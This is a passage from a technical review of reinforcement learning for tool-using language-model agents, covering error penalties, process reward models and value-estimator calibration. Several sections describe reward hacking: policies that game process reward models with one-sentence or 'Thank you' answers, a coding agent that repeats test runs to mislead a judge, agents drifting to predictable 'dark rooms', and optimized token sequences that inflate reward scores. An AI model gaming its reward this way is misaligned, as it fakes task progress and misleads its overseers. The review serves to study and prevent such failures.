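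Errors do not always decline when there is no penalty for them. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose tool calls became steadily more malformed under reinforcement learning. Eventually most of its outputs were just the tag that opens a tool call followed by the marker that ends the message. Supervised training on tool-use examples beforehand made the reinforcement learning stable. For a newer model that occasionally collapsed, it only delayed the collapse, but the model performed much better before then.

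### Giving up and avoiding tools

An agent can avoid future penalties by stopping. It gains from stopping when its chance of success is smaller than the penalties it expects. This is why Poolside penalizes attempts that end before a minimum number of tool calls.

Trained agents can give up after errors, but the known case doesn't show that penalties cause this. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tests how agents respond when a tool fails temporarily. An agent trained with reinforcement learning on reliable tools failed 808 of these tests. In 380 of them (47%), it made no further call, and it often told the user that the tool seemed to have failed and suggested trying again later. Training on deliberately disturbed tools reduced these cases to about 240, but wrong calls rose from 428 to about 460. The first agent may never have learned to retry, since its tools had always worked during training.

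Lu and Kankanhalli directly measured a shift away from tools, though they penalized computation rather than errors. As they raised the penalty from zero to its highest level, the share of questions that the agent answered without adapting a model rose from 11.8% to 39.8%. At the two intermediate levels, the agent used about 30% less computation and gave slightly more correct answers than with no penalty. A penalty on unnecessary steps helped even more in *VIKI-R* (2025), a paper on planning for teams of robots, where it raised accuracy on familiar kinds of task from 8.0% to 96.0%.

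Agents can also avoid tools when nothing penalizes their use. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model rewarded only for correct answers made about one tool call per question. A model first trained with rewards for tool use made three to five, even after those rewards ended. A trainer who sees tool use fall after adding an error penalty should therefore check whether it also falls in a run without the penalty.

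### Useful mistakes and harmful ones

KnowCoder-A1's scores dropped, but the explanation that penalties suppress trial and error is still a hypothesis. In ALFWorld, the penalized agent explored more. The difference may lie in what each agent could try without a penalty. Dupty and colleagues' agent was not penalized for its first failed action, only for getting the same reply again, when it could learn nothing new from the failure. KnowCoder-A1 was penalized for its first guess, even if the guess was right.

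Errors also do harm by staying in the history. *ProAS* (2026) classified the actions of a 1.5-billion-parameter agent and found that 41.6% of those in its successful ALFWorld episodes were unreasonable, as were 39.6% in WebShop. GRPO reinforces these actions along with the useful ones. *ProAS* also inserted four unreasonable turns into the history of one clean ALFWorld episode and sampled 50 continuations from the same state. The agent succeeded less often than with the clean history. The test covers a single starting point, but it supports penalizing mistakes that teach the agent nothing, because they can lower the chance of success by more than the wasted turns alone would.

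### Learning the format instead of the task

A penalty can use training signal that would otherwise improve the agent's choices. In group-relative training, this depends on how the trainer scales the advantages. Suppose eight attempts all succeed and one of them loses 0.1 for a malformed command. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so that attempt has an advantage of −2.65 and the others have +0.38. In a group with four successes and four failures, each failure has an advantage of only −1, so training discourages a successful attempt with one malformed command more strongly than a failed attempt.

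Lu and Kankanhalli avoid this by subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation. The attempt with the error then has an advantage of −0.09, compared with −0.5 for a failure in the mixed group. *FrogNano* (2026), on a small coding agent, instead discards groups whose attempts all have the same task score before it considers its penalty on long answers. The penalty can therefore rank attempts in a mixed group but can't create a training signal by itself. The penalty also applies only to successful attempts. Discarding groups in this way would work for error penalties too, although an agent that already succeeds every time would then never learn to clean up its format.

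If every attempt in a group incurs the same penalty, subtracting the group's average score cancels it. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) notes that its fixed penalty of 0.05 for speaking has no effect on training because every candidate in the group incurs it. Its penalty of 0.10 for an invalid request does affect training, because only some candidates incur it. An error that the agent makes in every attempt therefore goes uncorrected, however large the penalty.

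The claim that format training displaces task training still rests mostly on argument. The closest evidence comes from the robot planner. When Wang and colleagues removed all turn-level rewards for action quality, the agent completed slightly more tasks (36.5% instead of 34.1%), but the share completed without mistakes halved to 10.1%. This would be expected if some of the training signal had been going into cleaner execution, but the 2.4-point difference could also be chance.

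### When predictions stop being probabilities

A value estimator trained with penalties predicts success and errors together. With no discount, a final score of 0 or 1 and a penalty $c$ for each error, the value of a history is

$$V(h) = P(R=1 \mid h) - c\,N(h)$$

where $N(h)$ is the number of errors to expect from that point on. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success and should expect 1.5 more errors. The correct prediction is 0.55 with a penalty of 0.1, 0.66 with a penalty of 0.025 and 0.7 with none, although the agent and the situation are the same. Conversely, a prediction of 0.55 with a penalty of 0.1 could also describe an agent with a 58% chance of success and 0.3 expected errors. Predictions from runs with different penalties are therefore not comparable, and a rule that abandons attempts below a fixed value will abandon different ones in each run.

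Average returns have the same problem. With a penalty of 0.1 per error, the average return rises from 0.2 to 0.5 if the number of errors falls from three per episode to none while the success rate stays at 50%. A trainer who doesn't plot the success rate separately could mistake this rise for progress on the task.

*Knowledge is Not Enough* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses a reward scheme in which a failed episode can return almost as much as a solved one. It trains a tool-using agent with PPO in episodes of up to five turns. A successful call adds 0.1, a failed call subtracts 0.1, and a malformed output or a call to an invented tool subtracts 0.2. Finishing properly adds 0.2, running out of turns subtracts 0.5, and a judge adds 1 for a solved task or 0.5 for a partly solved one. Without discounting, an agent that makes four successful calls and then gives a wrong answer gets a return of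 0.6. An agent that sends three malformed outputs, makes one successful call and solves the task gets 0.7. An estimator that predicts both returns correctly therefore gives the failure and the success nearly the same value.

Part of this overlap comes from the bonus for successful calls. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) makes the reward for each tool call either 0 or negative, so the agent can't raise its return by making more calls. This reward is meant to stop the agent from earning other rewards with empty activity, such as running the same test several times to convince a judge that it had tried repeated fixes.

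### Separate estimates, policy-only penalties and fading

The most direct way to recover a success probability is to give the estimator two outputs, one for success and one for the number of remaining errors. The table shows the labels for both outputs in the shopping episode, with no discount and a penalty of 0.1.

| Turn | Label for success | Label for remaining errors | Single combined label |
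|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 (malformed command) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 to 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The trainer computes the value for PPO as the first output minus 0.1 times the second. This gives the same advantages as a single output if the predictions are accurate. The first output, which predicts success, can be trained with cross-entropy because its labels are never negative, and its predictions remain comparable when the penalty changes. If the trainer lowers the penalty to 0.025, neither output needs retraining until the policy changes. Liu and colleagues already use an estimator with two outputs, though theirs predict the expected return and the chance of completing the task. With no other rewards and no discount, the chance of completion minus the expected return would be the expected total penalty for errors.

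A second remedy is to train the estimator on the final score alone and subtract the penalty only from the advantage of the faulty turn. If the estimator predicts 0.7 before the malformed command and the purchase succeeds, the command's advantage with $\lambda = 1$ is 0.3 without the penalty and 0.2 with it. The advantages of other turns don't change. This also removes the main incentive to give up. For an agent with a 25% chance of success and three expected errors, stopping is better if the penalties count in the return. If each penalty counts only at its own turn, a valid next command is worth 0.25 and stopping is worth 0. But the agent then learns to avoid situations where errors are likely only to the extent that those situations affect the final score.

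Poolside's penalty on the tokens of a failed tool call is of this kind. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a language model trained for agent tasks, describes a more general version. Rules or a judge model identify faulty turns, and the trainer adjusts their advantages or excludes them from the update. Excluding turns also keeps infrastructure failures from counting against the agent.

Wang and colleagues tested a related method on their robot planner. When the agent tries to pick up or place an object and the action is invalid, they cap the turn's advantage at a small negative number, even if the episode goes well. They do the same for valid pick and place actions that achieve nothing, and guarantee a small positive advantage to those that improve the situation. Without these adjustments, completed tasks fell from 34.1% to 27.2%, and tasks completed without mistakes fell from 20.9% to 10.6%. The test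 removed all three adjustments together, so the cap on invalid turns may account for only part of the difference. The method also has no value estimator, so the test doesn't measure prediction accuracy.

A trainer can also fade the penalty out once errors are rare. In 20-turn episodes with errors on 5% of turns, a penalty of 0.1 per error lowers the expected return by 0.1, so removing it would make the estimator's predictions early in an episode too low by that amount. Once errors have fallen to 0.5% of turns, removing the penalty shifts these predictions by only 0.01, and they become success probabilities again. The trainer still has to watch the error rate, because errors may return.

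RODS uses an abrupt version of this remedy, dropping its reward for correct format after the first training stage, but Fang and colleagues did not measure the effect. In KnowCoder-A1, adding penalties to the first phase lowered scores by a further 1.8 to 5.1 points, which suggests that early penalties can do harm. However, that experiment had no run with penalties in the first phase alone, and it penalized guesses and slow queries. Early penalties on malformed commands may do less harm, because such commands are seldom useful experiments.

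## How intermediate reward models fail

A parser can detect a malformed command but not whether a valid command helped. When the environment can't check progress either, as in much research and debugging, a trainer can score each turn with a process reward model. These models make mistakes, and a policy trained on their scores tends to produce more of the outputs they overrate. Most of the detailed evidence comes from mathematics, where a step is easier to check than an agent's turn.

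### Where step scores come from

| Source | What the score measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Whether a person considers the step correct | Labelling is expensive |
| Sampled continuations | How often the policy succeeds from there | A high score can follow a wrong step |
| A language model as judge | Whether another model approves of the step | The judge has blind spots of its own |
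| Final outcomes | Which step judgements help to predict the result | No label marks the step itself |

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on the steps of maths solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used PRM800K to turn a 7-billion-parameter maths model into a process reward model. They replaced the output layer with a value head, trained only the head for three passes over the data, and then trained the whole network for one more.

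Sampling continuations from each step replaces human annotators with computation. However, the policy may correct a wrong step later in a continuation, so the step still gets a high score. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that these labels are often worse than human ones.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) obtains similar labels without restoring saved states. The policy attempts each task many times, and the label for an action is the average return of all attempts that took it after the same history. If three attempts open the same product page after the same search and two of them succeed, the action gets a label of 0.67. The resulting model, AgentPRM, estimates the action value $Q$ but serves as the reward. Another paper, *AgentPRM* (2025), uses the same name for a model that scores each step by its chance of reaching the goal and by its relation to the steps around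 it.

*FLARE* (2026) describes a model that learns from hindsight diagnoses of coding agents' failed attempts. A diagnostic pipeline works backwards through each attempt, using evidence such as the failed tests, to find where the error began. It labels the steps involved with a risk level, an error type and an explanation. The model, which has 4 billion parameters, then learns to produce these labels from the task, the current step and the earlier history, the only information available while the agent is working.

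*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIPS, a method that needs no step labels. A language model reads a finished attempt, writes out its reasoning, marks each step as right or wrong, and gives a verdict on the final result. The reward depends only on the verdict, but training reinforces the whole output, so reasoning that finds the real error becomes more likely if it leads to correct verdicts. The table shows scores on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a maths solution, for models built from the same 4-billion-parameter starting point.

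| Training | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 63.8 |
| Sampled continuations | 61.7 |
| Final outcomes, two earlier methods, 197,000 solutions | 41.5 and 45.3 |
| Final outcomes, TIPS, 3,200 solutions | 77.7 |

Most of the gain depends on the written reasoning. The same training improved F1 by 13.9 points with it, but by only 0.7 points when the model had to output its labels directly. However, this test uses existing solutions, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new outputs in response to the scores.

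### How training finds the errors

Suppose an agent can continue in 100 ways. Ninety-nine of them succeed half the time, and the process reward model correctly scores them 0.5. The last one never succeeds, but the model scores it 0.9. If the policy chooses each option equally often, the average score is 0.504 and the success rate is 49.5%, so the model looks almost perfect. Training on these scores then makes the policy choose the overrated option more often. Once it always chooses that option, the average score is 0.9 and the success rate is 0%.

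A trainer would struggle to find this error beforehand because the bad option makes up only 1% of the data. In practice, the data might not include that option at all. As training changes the policy, more of the policy's outputs fall outside the data used to train the process reward model, where the reward model's scores are less reliable. The reward model may also have learned to recognize something that merely accompanies good steps, such as a confident "therefore" or a call to the test suite, which is usually easier for the policy to produce than actual progress.

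### Sums that favour extra turns

Even reasonable scores can mislead when the training algorithm adds them up. Suppose a process reward model scores each turn in the shop between 0 and 1, giving 0.9 to a useful command, 0.2 to a malformed one and 0.8 to opening a plausible product.

| Episode | Turn scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the right shoe in five turns | 5 × 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
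| Buys it in six, with one malformed command | 5 × 0.9 and 0.2 | 4.7 | 0.78 | 0.2 |
| Opens products for 15 turns and buys nothing | 15 × 0.8 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The sum ranks the failure first, and it ranks the success with one error above the error-free success because the malformed command adds to the total. Adding a final score of 1 to each success doesn't change the order. The average and the minimum both rank the error-free success first, but they rank the failure above the success with one error. The minimum suits proofs better than agent tasks, because one wrong step can ruin a proof, while an agent can often recover from an error.

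Subtracting 1 from every turn score would remove the reward for length but create one for stopping. The three sums would be −0.5, −1.3 and −3, while an agent that made one good search and quit would get −0.1. With the final score included, the error-free success would return 0.5, which is better than quitting, but the success with one error would return −0.3, which is still worse than quitting.

### Mathematics: rising scores and wrong answers

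Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, put open process reward models for maths through three tests of increasing pressure. In the first, they edited existing solutions. Rewording changed most scores by less than 0.1, as it should. Edits that broke the link between question and solution, or made the reasoning wrong, should have lowered the scores sharply, but the average changes were uneven:

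| Edit | Qwen model | Skywork model |
|---|---|---|
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The paper's text says Skywork is better at detecting swapped questions, but these averages suggest the opposite. Both drops are small, considering that the solution answers a different problem.

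The second test searched for token sequences that raise the scores of flawed solutions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, a 100-token sequence optimized on eight solutions raised the average score of eight others from 0.305 to 0.924. The search largely failed against the 7-billion-parameter models, where Skywork's average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377 and Qwen's fell from 0.287 to 0.245.

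That resistance didn't protect the Qwen model in the third test. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME problems, with process scores as the only reward. With the small Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The researchers scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, so a single sentence with no mistakes in it could earn full marks.

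A policy this small solves almost no AIME problems before training, so its low accuracy afterward is weak evidence by itself. The stronger evidence is that its scores rose so much without a matching rise in accuracy. To find out why, the researchers reworded the Skywork-trained policy's solutions to a new set of problems while keeping the mathematics the same. Rewording lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning when accuracy stays near zero.

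Cheng and colleagues trace much of this exploitation to summation. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the lowest score still to come. If step $w$ has the lowest score $r_w$ of all, then

$$G_t = r_w \ \text{ for } t \le w, \qquad G_t = 0 \ \text{ for } t > w$$

In practice they multiply each score by a weight and leave the rest of the training code unchanged:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i$$

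With a small $\tau$, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. The table shows one of their training examples with $\tau = 1$. The first three steps are thoughts about the problem, and the other six are an attempt to solve it.

| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
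| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first mistake) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The solution is wrong, but summing the rewards strongly encourages the thinking steps and discourages every attempt at solving. A policy trained this way learns to think without solving anything. PURE discourages all nine steps, and it discourages the first mistake most strongly.

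With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five maths benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. With PURE, which takes the minimum instead, training stayed stable for over 200 steps and reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 achieved by training on final answers alone. Exploitation still began at step 270, when process scores rose while correct answers became rarer. The policy output "Thank you" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step from what came before, so the score can't reflect that no solution will follow. The policy trained on Qwen's scores exploited the same weakness, which suggests that taking the minimum delays exploitation without preventing it.

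A badly chosen baseline caused another failure. Suppose two solutions each have a total process reward of 0.5, and the trainer subtracts a baseline of 0.1 per step. A one-step solution keeps 0.4, while a five-step solution keeps 0. With this kind of baseline, the policy learned to put its whole solution into one very long step, leaving the process reward model no separate steps to check.

Cheng and colleagues also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems, which raised the average to 53.3. Most of this mixture's lead over answer-only training comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 compared with 60.0. On the other four, it averaged about 46 compared with about 45. But the mixture also beat answer-only training with two other starting models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points. All these figures come from the best saved version of each run, so they don't reflect any later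 collapse.

### Agents: repeated tests and predictable rooms

Choudhury reports the clearest case in agent tasks of a learned model's scores rising while success falls. Choudhury trained a 3-billion-parameter ALFWorld agent against a process reward model that had been trained on 10,000 attempts. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its process score on validation tasks kept rising. The algorithm ranks alternative outputs for the same turn and never adds scores across turns, so summation can't explain the decline. The policy had probably moved away from the kinds of attempts the process reward model was trained on. Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data to see whether disagreement between them would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose.

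*Lean4AgenticRL* shows how a coding agent can satisfy a judge without doing the work. The system divides an attempt into stages, such as finding a fault and repairing it. Code checks some of each stage's requirements, and a language model judges the rest. The system penalizes empty tool calls, such as repeated test runs, to keep the agent from misleading this judge. In a 30-step experiment without these penalties, a 9-billion-parameter agent sent 66.8% more repeated commands than before training. It solved 49.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.0% with the penalties and 44.0% before training. The exploitation therefore reduced the benefit of training but didn't eliminate it.

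A step reward can ruin training even when no learned model computes it. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, rewarded ALFWorld agents for predicting features of the next observation, such as their location. A program checked each prediction against the actual observation. The reward was 0.1 times the change in accuracy since the previous turn, so the total over an episode could not exceed 0.1, compared with 10 for success. The usual guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't cover this reward, despite its similar form, because the potential depends on the agent's own predictions. Agents with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all ended up predicting perfectly and completing no tasks.

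The collapse came from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group fails, the prediction rewards are among the few differences left, and the division scales them up. As with error penalties, their nominal size then hardly matters, and cutting the reward's weight to a tenth didn't prevent the collapse. Wang measured advantages with magnitudes between 5 and 9, which were this large because the software pooled up to 200 turns. Without the division, they were about 0.1. The agents moved towards predictable situations and failed more often, which produced more groups in which only prediction mattered.

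| 4-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld | Success late in training |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| The same, leaving out groups where every attempt fails | 39.6% |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward and no division | 52.6% |

Most of these figures come from single runs, but the collapse recurred across model sizes and group sizes. Removing the division prevented the collapse, though the prediction reward then gave no benefit. Agents that had already collapsed didn't recover when the division was removed. One argument for per-turn rewards is that they provide a gradient when every attempt fails. In these runs, that gradient was at full strength but trained the agent to do something useless. The same division would also enlarge the errors of a learned process reward model.

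### Why an agent's mistake is harder to locate

A wrong answer in mathematics usually follows from a wrong step, but an agent's failure often can't be tied to one invalid step. Fan and colleagues attribute this to missing actions, insufficient evidence and unproductive exploration. For example, an agent shopping for a shoe can send only sensible commands and still fail because it never opened the page that lists the shoe's material, or because it bought the shoe on too little evidence.

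Their results fit this explanation. TIPS raised their best model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. On AgentProcessBench, where the model must find the first bad response in an agent's attempt, accuracy rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the model still missed about half of the first errors.

Their theory gives a minimum for how much the model's reasoning must reveal about which steps are right. Let $D$ be the outcome, $Y$ the correct step labels, $R$ what the model knows before reasoning, $Z$ its written reasoning and $P_e$ its error rate on outcomes. Then

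$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

Here $I$ is the information the reasoning carries about the step labels, $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and $H_b$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. Suppose that success and failure are equally likely beforehand, which gives 1 bit, and that 10% of the model's verdicts are wrong, which subtracts 0.47. If the correct step labels would predict the outcome with 98% certainty, as they might in mathematics, the last term is 0.14 and the minimum is 0.39 bits. If they would predict it with only 75% certainty, the last term is 0.81 and the minimum is below zero. In that case the model may still learn to judge steps, but it no longer has to in order to give correct verdicts.

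Even in mathematics, training a model to judge outcomes more accurately doesn't always make it better at labeling steps. With one weaker starting model, outcome accuracy rose quickly, while the ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the model's responses start getting shorter.

### Bonuses, penalties and retraining

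*Lean4AgenticRL* combines several defences. The outcome counts as 1 or −1. A completed stage adds 0.5 if the attempt succeeds but only 0.2 if it fails, and an uncompleted stage subtracts the same amount. A tool call that matches a list of useless patterns, such as consecutive repetition, lowers the reward for that turn to −1 or less.

| | Turn in a completed stage | Turn in an uncompleted stage | Turn with a useless call |
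|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeds | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Attempt fails | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 or −1.2 |

Apart from useless calls, every turn in a successful attempt scores higher than any turn in a failed one. The system uses these step scores only when no attempt in the group succeeds or at least 75% do. Otherwise, the reward depends only on the outcome.

The cap on the stage bonus gives less protection than it appears to in the table, because the training algorithm compares the scores of turns from the same stage and divides the differences by their standard deviation. If every attempt fails and half the turns score −0.8 and half −1.2, their advantages are +1 and −1. A bonus of 0.02 would produce the same advantages. When every attempt fails, preventing exploitation therefore depends on the tool-call penalties and the accuracy of the stage checks.

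A trainer could go further and score steps only in successful attempts. The agent that opened products for 15 turns would then receive no reward. But groups without a success would again provide no training signal, and these are the groups where step scores could help most. The trainer would also need to average the step scores instead of adding them, because otherwise extra turns would still increase the reward for a successful attempt.

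Penalty-only scores remove the incentive to add turns, but they can make stopping early the better choice, as error penalties can. A fixed list of useless patterns also covers only the tricks its designers anticipated.

Retraining the process reward model deals with the shift in the policy's outputs. In each of three rounds, Choudhury collected 10,000 attempts with the current policy, trained a process reward model on them, and then improved the policy while keeping it close to the previous version. The success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. Each round's labels came from final scores, so retraining corrects the process reward model with new outcomes. Trainers still need to measure the success rate on separate tasks, because the process score does not show when exploitation begins. Trainers who know the correct intermediate states can avoid using a learned model. *TEV*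 (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing the agent's files with those states.

### A learned reward that helped coding agents

*FLARE* has the strongest result here for a learned reward for agents. It compares two reinforcement learning runs with the same starting model, data and number of attempts. One used only the pass-or-fail test result, and the other added scores from the diagnostic model.

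| Issues resolved | Pass or fail only | With learned scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 42.0% | 44.7% |
| SWE-Compass | 24.1% | 28.5% |
| Average | 37.8% | 41.2% |

The step scores depend partly on how often the agent succeeded when the researchers restarted attempts at steps with different labels. A safe step gets a higher score if steps labelled safe led to success unusually often, and a risky step gets a larger penalty if its kind of error usually led to failure. In a separate test on 18,000 attempts, the combined score ranked a passing attempt above a failing one 76% of the time.

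The system averages the step scores over the attempt and adds the average to the pass-or-fail result. Every token in the attempt then gets the same advantage, so the improvement must come from ranking attempts with the same test result rather than from crediting individual turns. For example, the step scores can place a near miss above a hopeless failure. Averaging also avoids the bias towards long episodes.

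The gains are consistent across all four benchmarks, but the paper gives only point estimates, so differences between training runs could account for part of them. The design could also allow some of the failures seen elsewhere. Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges small differences in the learned scores when every attempt fails. The penalty also grows each time the same type of error recurs. Before the other weights are applied, ten occurrences count as much as 175 single errors, so a successful attempt could score below a failed one.

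## How accurate the estimators are and what they inherit from the grader

A value estimator that always predicts the agent's average success rate is right on average, but it can't help anyone choose between two attempts. Researchers therefore measure accuracy in several ways. Most of these measures take the final score as correct, so they can't reveal mistakes in the score.

### Calibration, discrimination and action ranking

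An estimator is calibrated if its predictions match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the histories with a prediction of 0.7 should end in success. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the mean prediction and the success rate within bins of similar predictions, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

Discrimination is the ability to tell successful episodes from failed ones. Researchers usually measure it with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful episode receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failed one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

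Action ranking is the ability to correctly order alternative actions from the same history. Gao and colleagues tested it by running continuations after each action.

Suppose a shopping agent receives easy and hard requests equally often, and picks products A and B equally often. On the easy request, its true chance of success is 0.9 after picking A and 0.7 after picking B. On the hard one, the chances are 0.3 and 0.1. The table compares four estimators that make a prediction just after the agent picks.

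| Estimator | Easy request: A, B | Hard request: A, B | Calibration error | AUC | Better product ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the request | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | Never (always tied) |
| Uses only the product | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 0.60 | Always |
| Halves every true chance | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.85 | Always |
| Swaps the two products | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.75 | Never |

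The estimator that uses only the request is perfectly calibrated and has a high AUC, but it doesn't help the agent pick a product. The one that uses only the product has a low AUC, but it always gives the better product a higher score. Halving every predicted chance ruins calibration but leaves the AUC at 0.85, the highest possible here because luck also affects the outcome. An estimator that swaps the products has a respectable AUC of 0.75, but an agent that followed it would do worse than one that picked at random.

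### Which use needs which kind of accuracy

| Use | What has to be right | What does little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among finished attempts at one task | Which attempt has the highest score | An error shared by all attempts at the task |
| Accepting or abandoning attempts at a fixed threshold | Calibration near the threshold, and discrimination | The exact order of attempts well above or below the threshold |
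| Searching over next actions | The order of actions from the same history | An error shared by those actions |
| Rewarding attempts in group-relative training | The differences between attempts at the same task | An error shared by the whole group |

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, formalize the difference between choosing and training. For group-relative training, it is enough that the score $s$ of a history $h$ satisfies

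$$s(h) = V(h) + b$$

where the error $b$ is the same for every attempt in the group. Subtracting the group's average then removes $b$. For choosing, the scores only need to put the attempts in the right order. Suppose three attempts have true values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and the estimator gives them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. It selects the right attempt, but training on these scores would treat the second attempt as almost as bad as the third.

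When PPO uses $\lambda$ below 1, the changes in the estimator's prediction from one turn to the next have to be accurate, but with $\lambda = 1$ the estimator's errors only add noise.

### Low calibration error from uninformative predictions

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents to state their own confidence, including in an ALFWorld experiment where only 5.7% of steps led to success. Average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, and the paper attributes much of the improvement in calibration to the agents learning the average success rate. An estimator that always predicted 0.057 would have a calibration error of about zero, even though it couldn't tell which steps were more likely to succeed. There is better evidence that the agents learned to do this. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% led to success before training,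 compared with 56% to 66% afterwards.

An estimator can also do well on both calibration and discrimination by recognizing hard tasks. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter critic before the agent's first action. With a warm-up stage, the critic had a calibration error of 0.043 and separated two groups of questions with an AUC of 0.93. Without it, the critic predicted about 0.5 for every question, with an error of 0.238 and an AUC of 0.54. Because this test took place before the agent had acted, it doesn't measure whether the critic recognizes a good action later in the episode.

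More training can improve discrimination while worsening calibration. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a critic's AUC rose between training steps 200 and 300, but its precision at the threshold in use, meaning the share of accepted attempts that were successful, fell from 0.80 to 0.54. A developer who saved the checkpoint with the best AUC would also have had to choose a new threshold.

### Similar at choosing, different in training

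In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared two learned scorers for coding agents. Both are outcome reward models, which read a finished attempt and predict whether it will pass the tests, but they learn from the same labels as a value estimator. Choosing the highest-scored attempt raised the success rate by 4.7 points with scorer A and 4.5 points with scorer B. But when the scorers were used as rewards for reinforcement learning, training improved steadily with A and became unstable and collapsed with B.

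B's AUC was 0.095 lower than A's and its calibration error was about three times as large, so the comparison can't separate the effects of discrimination and calibration. Choosing an attempt depends only on which one scores highest, whereas training uses every attempt's score. The training method was group-relative, so an error shared by all attempts at a task would have cancelled. Errors that differed between attempts at the same task are therefore the more likely cause of the collapse.

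Another experiment shows how little choosing depends on calibration. Shum and colleagues varied the mix of successful and failed attempts in the training data and tested the resulting scorers on attempts by a large coding model:

| Successful to failed attempts | AUC | Calibration error | Success when choosing among 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1 to 8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

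The final scorer, SWE-RM, raised this coding model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6% by selecting among its attempts. This gain required a long context window. A scorer limited to 32,000 tokens could process only 12.5% of attempts, and selecting with it gave a success rate of 67.4%. Raising the limit to 256,000 tokens let it process every attempt and increased the success rate to 74.4%.

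For reinforcement learning, the researchers added SWE-RM's score, which lies between 0 and 1, to a reward based on the tests. A passing attempt received 1 plus the score, a failing one received the score alone, and an unfinished one received the score minus 0.5, so a failure could never receive more than a success. The agent trained this way solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when trained with the tests alone. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the results were 32.5% with the combined reward, 30.0% with the tests alone, and 15.0% with a poorly calibrated scorer.

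### A critic trained on code survival

Real users seldom supply tests that settle whether an agent succeeded. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter critic for OpenHands on users' sessions. They divided the sessions into segments, each starting with a user's request and ending when the agent declared itself finished. They measured success by code survival, the share of a segment's added or modified lines that remain in the final merged code.

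Only 4% of about 152,000 segments had this label. A language model marked each segment for up to 24 behavioural features, such as insufficient testing, looping on failed actions or a frustrated reply from the user. The critic learned to predict these features along with success, so it could also train on segments without the label.

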